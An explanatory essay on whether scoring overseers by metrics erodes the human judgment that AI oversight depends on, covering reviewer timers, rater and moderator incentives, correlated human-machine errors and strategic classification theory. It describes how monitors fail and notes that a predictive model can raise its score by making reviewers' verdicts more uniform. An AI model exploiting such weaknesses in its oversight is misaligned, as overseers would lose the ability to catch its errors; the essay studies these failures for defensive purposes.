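# Does adapting to algorithmic metrics weaken the human judgment that AI oversight relies on?

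## What human judgment does AI oversight rely on, and how could metrics affect it?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people, called overseers, check what an AI system does and produces, and correct or stop it when it goes wrong. Governments and AI companies rely on it, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and they measure its success by the harm it prevents.

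A human overseer adds little if they fail on the same cases as the AI, so they need to bring judgment that the AI lacks. But software now times, grades and ranks many overseers, and people tend to change how they work to score well. Those changes might damage the judgment they are there to provide.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The eyes of Amazon* (2022) describes how human reviewers support a computer-vision system in Amazon's warehouses. It draws on interviews with 33 current and former employees, 21 of them video reviewers. Cameras film "stowers", the workers who put products on shelves, and the system works out where each product went. Amazon says the system is 95% accurate. When it cannot settle a case, a reviewer in India or Costa Rica watches a short video, decides whether the stower placed the item successfully, and marks where it is. The system then learns from the reviewer's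 answer.

Throughout, a timer on the reviewer's screen measures their "takt" time, the average time they spend per video. Managers also expect accuracy of 95 to 99.5%. A former reviewer gave the Bureau a ranking of 25 reviewers, in which the fastest averaged 5.7 seconds, the slowest averaged 13, and the bottom four names appeared in red. Reviewers with a poor takt time risked retraining, discipline or losing their job. Amazon disputed a number of the allegations and said the reporters had selected a handful of anecdotes to paint a misleading picture.

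The Bureau documented headaches, eye pain and boredom but not error rates, so its reporting does not establish that the timer made anyone's decisions worse. It does show how the timer could do so, because reviewers who spend another ten seconds on an unclear clip lower their rank. GIZ's *Engineered precarities* (2026), a report for the German development agency on people who label data and moderate content, describes systems similar to Amazon's across the industry, in which speed and accuracy scores can trigger a warning or removal. One expert told the researchers about a limit of 50 seconds per task.

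Takt time is a metric, meaning a number or grade that a fixed procedure produces and that rewards or decisions depend on. The software that computes it is an automated evaluator, meaning anything automated that grades people or their work, from a scoring formula to a language model.

### Where oversight uses human judgment

AI oversight relies on human judgment as early as training. Chatbot developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers earn high predicted scores. The chatbot can therefore learn to make mistakes that raters habitually miss. Raters need to give their honest preferences and know enough to catch errors in fluent prose.

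Companies have reason to check that annotators are providing human judgment. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that the builders of one large preference dataset removed more than 350 annotators who had failed multiple quality or performance checks, for reasons that included pasted feedback and suspected use of AI tools. But annotators are hard to grade. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that competent annotators prefer different answers, so an unexpected choice is not proof of a mistake. A company that scores annotators on agreement will sometimes penalize a considered opinion.

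People also evaluate models after they are built, which takes expertise and time, both of which are scarce. According to RAND, the American research institute, expert grading is slow and costly, and language models that grade in place of experts diverge from them, particularly in specialized scientific and safety-critical fields. Human graders do not always have the time or knowledge they need. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reprints in full a Guardian investigation in which Varsha Bansal interviewed ten current and former workers who rate the output of Google's AI products for a contractor. One had her time limit cut from 30 minutes to 15 for reading, fact-checking and rating about 500 words. Another had to check answers on astrophysics and mathematics, subjects of which he said he had "no knowledge". Google replied that the ratings are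 one of many measures of how well its systems work and do not directly affect its models.

Overseeing AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little direction, requires a different kind of judgment. An agent may ask permission before it edits a file or runs a command. To answer well, the user has to know what the agent has done, what it plans to do and what the next step could break. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how a stream of such requests produces "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. It also reports that experienced developers fall back on shortcuts, such as trusting that an agent will follow its stated plan.

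Many of these lapses stem from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. For example, Amazon traced one incident on its retail site to an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

Other overseers review automated decisions about people, such as whom to hire, discipline, or treat as a match for a face on camera. California's No Robo Bosses Act will require employers to have a person corroborate an automated system's output before relying primarily on it to discipline or fire someone. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) raises the concern that this person may have nothing to check the output against except the system's own numbers. Colorado's new hiring rules come closer to listing what a real review involves. According to Staney's *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*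 (2026), an employer who wants to show that an AI score did not sway a decision needs evidence of what other material the reviewer consulted, how long they could spend on the case, and whether they were free to overrule the score. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) reports on facial recognition research which found that people differ widely in their ability to tell faces apart, so the same safeguard can be strong or weak depending on who does the review.

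Auditors review the record afterwards, across many cases. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one AI-written report, from slower layers in which a developer watches for a gradual decline in the system's performance or a hospital's compliance officer orders retraining. Auditors need to be independent of the people whose work they review, and they need records that contain more than the metric. If frontline reviewers approve nearly everything because approval is quick, the log will show high agreement between people and the machine, and an auditor who has only the log could easily mistake that agreement for accuracy.

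### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The suspicion that measurement spoils what it measures is much older than these systems. Central bankers had hoped to steer the economy by a statistical relationship between the money supply and other quantities. In "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience" (1975), Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, remarked that any such regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The best-known version, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paraphrase.

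The psychologist Donald Campbell stated a related law in "Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change" (1976). He wrote that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". His examples include school tests and police statistics.

If Goodhart's law holds for the Amazon reviewers, managers gradually become unable to tell from takt time who is good at the job. If Campbell's law holds, the reviewing itself gets worse, and only that amounts to a failure of oversight. Neither law indicates how large the effect is.

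Both describe consequences of reactivity, the change in behavior that measurement causes. Some of that change is improvement in what the score is meant to measure, and some is gaming, which raises the score without that improvement. Gaming occurred at Amazon in 2026 on KiroRank, an internal leaderboard of AI use. Several employees admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated to climb it, one of them after managers complained that they were not using AI enough. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that the leaderboard was a beta version used by only some employees, and shut it down on May 29.

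Metrics meant to protect oversight can also become targets. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking how long overseers spend on each approval and how often they disagree with the agent, but acknowledge that these measures are subject to Goodhart's law. For example, a reviewer who knows that their employer counts disagreements could disagree a few times just to raise the count.

### The chain from metric to missed error

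The claim that metrics erode oversight has four steps: people adapt to a metric, adapting changes how they judge, their judgment becomes less accurate or less independent of the machine, and oversight then misses more of the machine's errors.

Content moderation in India shows how adapting to metrics might weaken human oversight of algorithms. Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025), in *To let content be or not be*, interviewed 16 moderators who review posts flagged by an algorithm or a user. According to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025), they typically faced about 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, which leaves 15 to 20 seconds for each. They learned to take the quick cases first. On some platforms, removing a post took two steps and making it less visible took four, so moderators were more likely to remove it. One told the researchers, as quoted in NRI Affairs, that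 they "would never recommend de-ranking content as it would take time". The researchers conclude, from interviews and observation rather than a count of errors, that harmful posts stay up and innocent ones come down.

That moderator may know that de-ranking is the right answer. Judging a case is separate from submitting a verdict, and a metric can distort the verdict while the judgment stays sound. The damage could occur in at least four ways, which differ in whether the metric affects the judgment itself or only the verdict.

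Internalization means that a person adopts the metric's standard as their own, even when no score is at stake. A moderator who has spent a year removing posts with flagged words, for example, starts to think that a post without them is harmless. Information loss means that people stop collecting or using evidence that the metric does not count, as when a loan officer no longer phones an applicant's employer because only the credit score affects the decision. Conformity pressure is reward or punishment that makes agreeing with the system safer than disagreeing. An overseer under that pressure approves an output they believe is wrong because overrides count against them. Deskilling means that people lose an ability through lack of practice or never acquire it. A radiologist who rarely reads a scan unaided, for example, might stop noticing what the software misses.

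The routes call for different remedies. Conformity pressure should ease soon after an employer changes the reward, because the overseer's knowledge is intact. Internalization and deskilling would outlast the metric. Deskilling also doesn't require a metric, only a tool that does the work. Metrics contribute when targets push people toward the tool. The Indian moderators, for example, relied on automated removal of flagged phrases because it was faster than assessing the content themselves. How much skill people lose this way is unsettled. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, call the best-known field evidence, from medicine, a contested first signal.

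### Whose behavior the evidence describes

In the Amazon case, the reviewer is both an overseer and someone scored by software, but these are often different people. At the company's warehouse in Bolton, England, stowers had to stay within view of the cameras and use "clean and straight movements" so that the system could follow them. They adapted to the system without overseeing it. Much of the research on metrics concerns people in the stowers' position, such as borrowers with credit scores or universities in a league table.

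Evidence about people who are scored shows that they respond to metrics, but it leaves open whether metrics affect the judgment of people who oversee AI. For example, a borrower might rearrange their debts to raise a credit score. This doesn't show how a loan officer judges applications unless there is reason to think that the officer faces a similar incentive and that it is tied to the verdicts themselves, as is sometimes the case. People also move between these roles. One of the Costa Rican reviewers became a team leader and gained access to the software that tracked everyone else's inactivity.

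People who adapt to the metrics that score them can also weaken oversight without changing the overseer's judgment. If job applicants all write for the screening software, the recruiter who reviews its choices has less informative résumés to work from. The recruiter then needs better evidence, and retraining would achieve little.

### What would count against each link

The first link fails wherever people behave the same with a metric as without one. Results so far are mixed. In an online experiment reported in *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026), workers who knew an AI would judge them produced more, but the quality was lower after controlling for quantity. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected labels that an AI had suggested, and bonuses for the top performers made no meaningful difference to how well they did it. The annotators' attitudes mattered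 more, as those who viewed AI favorably left more of its errors uncorrected. A bonus for top performers is a weaker incentive than the threat of losing one's job, so this result is evidence against the link only in that setting.

Evidence against the second link would be people who adapt to a metric without changing how they judge. The employees who cheated on KiroRank knew they were cheating, and there is no sign that they came to see pointless AI use as good work. A fair test would compare overseers' private decisions on matched, unscored cases before and after a period of scoring. If those decisions stay the same, the metric has changed only the verdicts they submit. That result would rule out internalization but not conformity pressure, which harms oversight only through the submitted verdicts.

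The third link can fail because adapting to a metric sometimes improves judgment. An accuracy score built on reliable reference answers might teach overseers to notice more. Evidence of this would be that scored overseers do at least as well as unscored ones on cases with known answers, and that their mistakes occur no more often on the cases the machine gets wrong.

At the last link, a second reviewer or a later audit may catch the errors that the first person let through, so the number that reach the outside world may not rise. Overseers also miss many errors without any influence from metrics. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomized trial in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI whose reliability the researchers lowered in stages from 90% to zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%, and only 12.5% of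 them volunteered that the system had become worse. The trial tested a single skill in a laboratory, and 38% of the participants were still in training, but the researchers varied the AI's reliability, not anyone's pay or rank. A high rate of missed errors among scored overseers is therefore weak evidence that the metric harms oversight until someone compares them with unscored overseers of the same system.

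## Why does it matter whether the overseer's errors are independent of the machine's?

An overseer can get worse by making more errors or by making the same errors as the machine. Making the same errors often does more harm, and it can happen while the overseer's overall accuracy stays the same.

An overseer's errors are independent of the machine's if the overseer is no more likely to be wrong when the machine is wrong than when it is right. Suppose software decides whether insurance claims are fraudulent, and a reviewer reads the same claims and gives their own verdict. A colleague investigates the claims they disagree on and no others, so the software's mistake gets through only when the reviewer makes it too.

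### The probability that both are wrong

For yes-or-no verdicts, the probability that both are wrong is:

P(both wrong) = m_a·m_h + ρ·√(m_a(1 − m_a)·m_h(1 − m_h))

m_a is the machine's error rate, m_h is the human's, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors. ρ is zero when the errors are independent and positive when they tend to fall on the same cases. The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the overlap that correlation adds.

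To derive the formula, we mark each case 1 if the machine is wrong and 0 if it is right, and do the same for the human. The covariance of the two sets of marks is the probability that the machine and the human are both wrong, minus m_a·m_h. Dividing this by the product of the two standard deviations, √(m_a(1 − m_a)) and √(m_h(1 − m_h)), gives ρ, and rearranging gives the formula.

Say the software is wrong on 5% of claims and the reviewer on 10%. Out of 10,000 claims, the software makes 500 errors. If the reviewer's errors are independent of the software's, the reviewer is also wrong on a tenth of those 500, so 50 get through (0.5% of all claims) and the reviewer catches 90%. If the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.3, about 246 get through (2.5%) and the reviewer catches only about half.

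The reviewer still makes 1,000 errors, but is now wrong on 49% of the claims that the software gets wrong and on 8% of the rest. A test on a random sample of claims would put their accuracy at 90% in both situations. A reviewer who makes twice as many errors, but independently of the software's errors, lets through only 100 of the software's mistakes, or 1% of all claims.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply the same formula to pairs of AI models that judge false claims. They point out that with error rates of 5% and 10%, both models can be wrong on the same case ten times as often as if their errors were independent. Both are then wrong in 5% of cases rather than 0.5%, so a reviewer with the 10% error rate would miss every error made by a machine with the 5% rate.

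Several of the ways metrics might damage judgment would also make the reviewer's errors overlap more with the software's. A reviewer who has internalized the software's standard, or who looks only at the data it uses, is likely to be misled by the same claims. A reviewer who approves its verdicts to stay out of trouble copies its errors. Deskilling would first raise the reviewer's own error rate, and would add to the overlap if they began to rely on the software's answer. An employer who tests only for accuracy could therefore miss much of the damage.

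### Why agreement rates mislead

Counting how often reviewers agree with a system is easy because it doesn't require knowing the right answers. But on a yes-or-no decision, a reviewer and a system agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. In the insurance example, where the software is wrong on 5% of claims, agreement rises from 86% to 90% as the share of the software's errors that the reviewer catches falls from 90% to about half. The table shows this alongside results for other reviewers of the same software.

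| Reviewer | Reviewer's error rate | ρ | Both wrong | Software's errors caught | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 0 | 0.5% | 90% | 86% |
| Independent, twice as many errors | 20% | 0 | 1% | 80% | 77% |
| Overlapping errors | 10% | 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% | 90% |
| Greatest possible overlap | 10% | 0.69 | 5% | 0% | 95% |
| Independent, more accurate | 2% | 0 | 0.1% | 98% | 93% |

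A manager who sees reviewers' agreement with the machine climb above 90% can't tell whether the reviewers have become excellent or have stopped catching errors. The second is more likely if the manager also rewards agreement. To find out, the manager needs cases with known answers, such as planted errors.

Gorbett and colleagues propose a check that finds some shared errors without an answer key. They give two overseers a pair of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". An overseer who accepts both statements must be wrong about one, so if both overseers do this, they share an error. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, the check exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' text answers. It can't expose the rest, in which both overseers accept the false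 statement and reject the true one, because without an answer key those answers look the same as correct ones.

### How much a panel adds

Adding reviewers helps less when their errors are correlated. If the average correlation between their errors is ρ, n reviewers are equivalent to about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Five reviewers at ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent reviewers. Adding more at the same correlation never raises that number above 1/ρ, which is two in this case.

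*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine AI models from seven developers, all released in 2025 or earlier. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had also labelled. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model at 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%.

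Agreement among all nine models was also much weaker evidence than it appeared. When they all gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

Panels of people did better than the models, providing the equivalent of an estimated 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes across three datasets. The comparison is rough because Kohli simulated these panels by drawing ten labels per item from the pooled human answers, and used the majority view of the same people as the answer key.

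In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), shared errors limited the accuracy of a larger panel. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions.

Mixing people and models can help if they make different mistakes. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, groups that combined physicians with language models outperformed groups of only physicians or only models across more than 2,000 written medical cases.

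### Shared errors between AI models

Raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity between models because it rises with accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) therefore subtracts the agreement expected by chance, then divides the result by its maximum possible value. The measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, which matters when questions have more than two options.

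Researchers compared 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when the models came from different developers. They also had nine models grade other models' written answers without an answer key. The graders favored models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen grader marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67% of a more accurate Llama model's answers.

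*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models have more correlated errors. When a Google model and a model from the company Writer both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 99.9% of the time, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them.

Choosing an overseer from a different model family may help less than one would expect. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to infer a model's verdict on a claim from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, two models' errors had an average correlation of 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them, and with another type of classifier this share was slightly higher across families. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% for individual pairs, so an organization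 that picks an overseer by family alone could easily end up with a worse pair.

### Shared errors between people and models

Fewer studies have measured the correlation between human and machine errors. The most direct evidence comes from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), which collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions. Many of the questions resembled oversight work, such as deciding whether a model was being deceptive or an agent's plan was unsafe. The study compared the most common answer from three people with the answers of two AI models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini.

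People working without AI help answered 62.5% of the questions correctly, and Sonnet answered 65.3% correctly. Both were wrong on 22% of the questions, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent. People were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. The correlation between human and model errors was about 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the two models' errors. Human errors were therefore far from independent of the models' errors, but human judgment still added more than a second model did.

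That share fell when people had AI help. Some saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale, and were right on only 20.6% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone. Others worked through subtasks that Gemini had set out and often filled in. They were right on 21.8% of the questions Gemini got wrong, compared with 36.2% for people without help. Although this second group corrected fewer of the machine's errors, their accuracy across all questions was 64.5%, higher than that of people without help.

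The researchers couldn't confirm that they had assigned people to these conditions at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. They also advertised a fixed payment, so the result concerns only exposure to an AI's suggestions. A metric that rewarded people for agreeing with the AI might have a larger or smaller effect.

The correlation between human and AI errors varies widely between tasks. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) found a correlation of 0.22 for forecasts of the results of 43 social science experiments. It was 0.96 on a set of general forecasting questions, but the human forecasts had about twice the squared error of answering 50% to every question, so that result may be weak evidence about competent overseers.

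Byun and Wilder also tried to make the AI's errors less like people's. When they prompted it to reason as a contrarian about the social science experiments, its forecasts became less accurate, but the correlation between its errors and people's fell to −0.34. Combining these forecasts with the human ones gave a slightly lower error than combining the original AI forecasts with the human ones. This was the only one of 12 pairings of prompt and task that turned a positive correlation negative.

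People and models can also share errors without either having adapted to the other. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) examined forecasts on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. Forecasts people made before ChatGPT's release already leaned too high or too low on similar topics to those of later language models, with a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. Spiro suggests that the models had learned human biases from their training data. Five topics are weak evidence, but the result means that a high correlation between overseers' and machines' errors doesn't show that a metric caused it. Researchers would also need to know how correlated the errors were before the scoring began.

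Spiro also looked for signs that the models had influenced Metaculus forecasts after ChatGPT's release. The study found none, but it had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

### When independence is not enough

Independence is useful only if the reviewer knows enough to be right when the machine is wrong. A reviewer who decides by tossing a coin is independent of the machine. In the insurance example, this reviewer would catch half of the software's errors, about as many as the reviewer whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 with the software's. But in 10,000 claims, the coin-tossing reviewer would also dispute 4,750 correct verdicts, compared with about 750 for the other reviewer.

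On many tasks, ordinary people don't know enough to correct a model's errors. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested people against GPT-5-mini on questions that ranged from graduate-level science to spotting deception. The majority answer from several people was right 49.9% of the time, and the model was right 68.9% of the time. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. On the questions where the model was least confident, showing people its two likeliest answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, mainly because they adopted correct suggestions.

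Independence also helps little unless someone can tell which is right when the human and the machine disagree. If the insurance reviewer's verdict always replaced the software's, 10% of final decisions would be wrong however correlated their errors were, twice as many as with the software alone. Gaube and colleagues warn that human oversight can introduce errors in this way. Shi and colleagues tested 260 setups for choosing between human and AI answers, mostly by comparing the confidence attached to each. Even with the best-performing rule for each setup, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points lower than if they had always used whichever source was more accurate overall.

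Finally, some convergence between people and machines is good, because people can learn the right answer from a machine. In Shi and colleagues' study, both kinds of AI help were associated with a rise of more than 30 percentage points in accuracy on questions about when it is appropriate to treat groups of people differently. But on factual questions, people who saw the three candidate answers, which came from a model without web search, scored 26 points lower than people without help.

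## How do people respond to a scoring rule they can see?

When people can see how a rule scores them, they can work out which changes would get them a better result and how much effort or money those changes would take. Strategic classification, a branch of machine learning theory, studies how this affects the rule's accuracy. It usually deals with applicants and borrowers, but the same reasoning applies to overseers whose own work is scored, such as the Amazon reviewers with a timer on their screens.

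*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts with an example from school admissions. The number of books in a home predicts how well a child does at school, so an admissions office might want to count them. But parents who learn that the office counts books can buy ones that nobody will read.

The researchers model the problem as a game with two moves. An institution publishes a classifier f, a rule that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) a person with features x. Each person may then change their features from x to y at a cost c(x, y). Their best response is:

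Δ(x) = argmax_y [f(y) − c(x, y)]

People choose the features that give them the best result after subtracting the cost of changing them. Rejection counts as −1 and acceptance as +1, so a rejected person changes their features only if they can get accepted at a cost of less than 2. The institution wants to classify as many people correctly as possible, where the correct label depends on their original features. It knows the costs, so it can choose a rule that allows for how people will respond.

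Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and people at 0.6 or above are qualified. Passing is worth 1 and faking costs 4 per unit of score, so nobody will inflate their score by more than 0.25. A cut-off of 0.6 then admits everyone above 0.35, including the unqualified quarter of the population between 0.35 and 0.6.

A cut-off of 0.85 restores accuracy, because only people above 0.6 find it worthwhile to reach. But qualified people between 0.6 and 0.85 now have to fake a higher score to pass, which on average takes effort equal to half the value of passing. The total effort that goes into faking is the same under both cut-offs, but the higher one shifts it from unqualified people to qualified ones.

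Finding the best rule is harder when there are many features. Hardt and colleagues give a method that is efficient under some assumptions about how hard features are to change. In tests on spam from a Brazilian social network, it beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed only a little. Without such assumptions, they prove that even getting close to the best rule is computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this result to finding a rule that is only better than slight variations of it, so an institution that adjusts its rule piece by piece may take impractically long to reach one.

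### When some people can fake more cheaply

The higher cut-off works in this example because everyone faces the same cost. Suppose instead that faking costs half the population 2 per unit of score and the other half 8. People with the low cost can add up to 0.5 to their score, and people with the high cost only 0.125. Someone who shows a score of 0.85 might have a true score of 0.4 or 0.8. A cut-off of 0.85 now admits unqualified people with the low cost and rejects some qualified people with the high cost, and no cut-off brings the error rate below about 19%.

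The economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik analyze this blurring in "Improving Information from Manipulable Data" (2022). The more a decision depends on data that people can manipulate, the more they manipulate the data and the less it reveals. Frankel and Kartik conclude that decision-makers should commit to relying on such data less than its accuracy seems to justify. In the example, halving the value of passing halves how much everyone fakes, and the lowest possible error rate falls to about 9%. The commitment is hard to keep because the score becomes more informative once people fake less, which tempts the institution to rely on it more again.

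### Gaming and improvement

The changes described so far have all been fake, but people can also make real ones. A student can raise an exam grade by cheating or by studying, and a school wants to encourage studying. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?*, work out when a scoring rule can encourage the effort an evaluator wants. In their model, people divide their effort among several activities, and the evaluator sees only the features that these activities raise. If people can raise their features by moving effort from an activity the evaluator wants to one it doesn't, no rule based on those features will produce the wanted effort.

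Suppose an insurer scores its claims reviewers on the number of claims they close and the length of their written reasons. An hour of investigation closes four claims and produces 800 words, while an hour of pasting stock paragraphs closes 12 and produces 2,400. Pasting scores higher however the insurer weights the two measures, so the insurer has to score something that only investigation raises, such as the number of planted errors a reviewer catches.

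A more elaborate formula wouldn't solve this. As Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues (2022) explain in *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve*, Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that a weighted sum can encourage any effort that a more complicated formula can, as long as the complicated formula never lowers a score when a feature increases. That result applies to one person, or to people whose effort affects their features in the same way. When those effects differ between people, complicated formulas can sometimes do more.

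People also respond differently to a pass mark than to a running score. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) points out that people facing a pass mark put in enough effort to be reasonably sure of passing, whereas people in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model always gain by scoring higher. A ranking like Amazon's resembles the running score, because even a fast reviewer can move up by going faster.

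To tell gaming from improvement, an institution needs to know whether the behavior it rewards causes the quality it wants. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) gives the example of a hypothetical software company that favors applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Applicants who contribute more in order to get hired are improving if contributing makes people better programmers, but they are gaming if good programmers simply tend to contribute more, because the extra contributions then leave their skill unchanged. Records of past applicants could show the same correlation between contributions and skill in both cases.

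Miller and colleagues define the improvement that a rule f produces as:

I(f) = E[Y after people adapt to f] − E[Y]

Y is the quality the institution cares about, such as programming skill, and E is the average over the population. The rule encourages improvement if I(f) is positive. They prove that any general method for finding such rules could also be used to discover which features cause Y, so designing good incentives is at least as hard as identifying causes.

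A scoring rule sometimes works better if it keeps features that don't cause the outcome of interest. For example, a high exam grade doesn't cause knowledge, but grading exams still encourages learning if studying is the easiest way to get a high grade.

An employer that scores overseers faces the same problem. Good overseers may have had high scores in the past, but that doesn't mean an overseer who works to raise their score will become a better judge.

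A stricter cut-off can sometimes lead people to improve instead of gaming the score. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) studies people who can either manipulate their score or improve, which takes more effort but tends to raise the score further. It finds that a firm that anticipates gaming sets a stricter cut-off, which can lead unqualified people to choose improvement.

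We can show this by adding a training course to the original example, in which faking costs 4 per unit of score. The course costs 0.8 and really raises a person's score by 0.4. With a cut-off of 0.6, someone at 0.5 fakes the missing 0.1 at a cost of 0.4. With a cut-off of 0.85, faking would cost them 1.4, more than passing is worth, so they take the course and become qualified. But someone at 0.3, who would have taken the course to reach 0.6, gives up when the cut-off is 0.85.

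Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, identify conditions under which a demanding rule makes no errors once people have adapted. The rule uses only features that cause the outcome. A lender might count income, which affects whether people repay, and ignore education, which in the researchers' example is only correlated with repayment. Applicants who want the loan badly enough then raise their incomes and become able to repay. The conditions are strict, because everyone whose outcome is uncertain must be able to improve enough to remove the uncertainty. If some people can't, ignoring education discards information that would help predict who will repay.

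### When predictions change what they predict

Institutions usually retrain a scoring rule on new data, which reflect how people responded to the previous rule. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default charges them more interest, which makes default more likely.

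Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the data that result from using a model with parameters θ, and ℓ for the loss, which measures how wrong a prediction is. A model θ_PS is performatively stable if:

θ_PS = argmin_θ E_{Z∼D(θ_PS)} [ℓ(Z; θ)]

Here Z is a person's features and outcome. The formula means that no other model does better on the data that result from using this one, so retraining gives the same model again. Strategic classification is the special case in which the data change because people alter their features to get a better result.

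A stable model can still be much less accurate than the best one. In the original cut-off example, suppose the institution starts with a cut-off of 0.6 and later learns who was qualified. It raises the cut-off by 0.01 whenever the latest data suggest that this would reduce its errors. In the first round, everyone between 0.35 and 0.6 fakes a score of exactly 0.6, and they all turn out to be unqualified, so the institution raises the cut-off.

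The cut-off stops moving at 0.73. At that point, slightly more than half of the people who fake their way to it are qualified, so rejecting them all looks worse than accepting them all. The rule is stable but gets 12% of decisions wrong, whereas a cut-off of 0.85 would make no errors.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges on a stable model if the loss function has a suitable shape and a small change to the model causes only a small change in the data. Under similar conditions, stable models are also close to the best one. A loss that counts errors, as in the cut-off example, doesn't have a suitable shape. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that models can reach stability under much weaker conditions, as long as the learning algorithm does nearly as well over time as the best fixed model. Retraining may therefore settle quite often,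 and an institution shouldn't take this as a sign that its rule is right.

When predictions affect outcomes, a model can also reduce its error by making people more predictable. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time when the predicted chance of heads is 50%, and each percentage point added to the prediction raises the true chance by 0.2 points. A prediction of 70% raises the true chance to 74%, and repeated retraining settles at 75%, where the prediction matches the true chance. A prediction of 83% is too high, since the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time, but its average squared error is lower than at 75% because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

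This could matter wherever developers judge a model by how well it predicts reviewers' verdicts, because the model would score higher if its output made those verdicts more uniform. Ordinary accuracy checks might not reveal this influence. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape the data even when no efficient test can distinguish its predictions from the true outcomes.

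### Whether to keep the rule secret

Institutions often hide their rules to prevent gaming. Hardt and colleagues doubt that secrecy works for long, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from past decisions. Regulations also sometimes require disclosure. Researchers disagree about whether rules are more accurate while they stay secret.

*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which full disclosure works badly. Scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and people at 1.9 or above are qualified. People gain 1 from passing and lose 1 for each point they fake, so they are willing to fake almost a full point. Because the scale ends at 2, the institution can't raise the cut-off far enough to stop them. If it has to publish its cut-off, its best choice is 2. Everyone above 1 then fakes a score of 2, and only 55% of decisions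 are correct.

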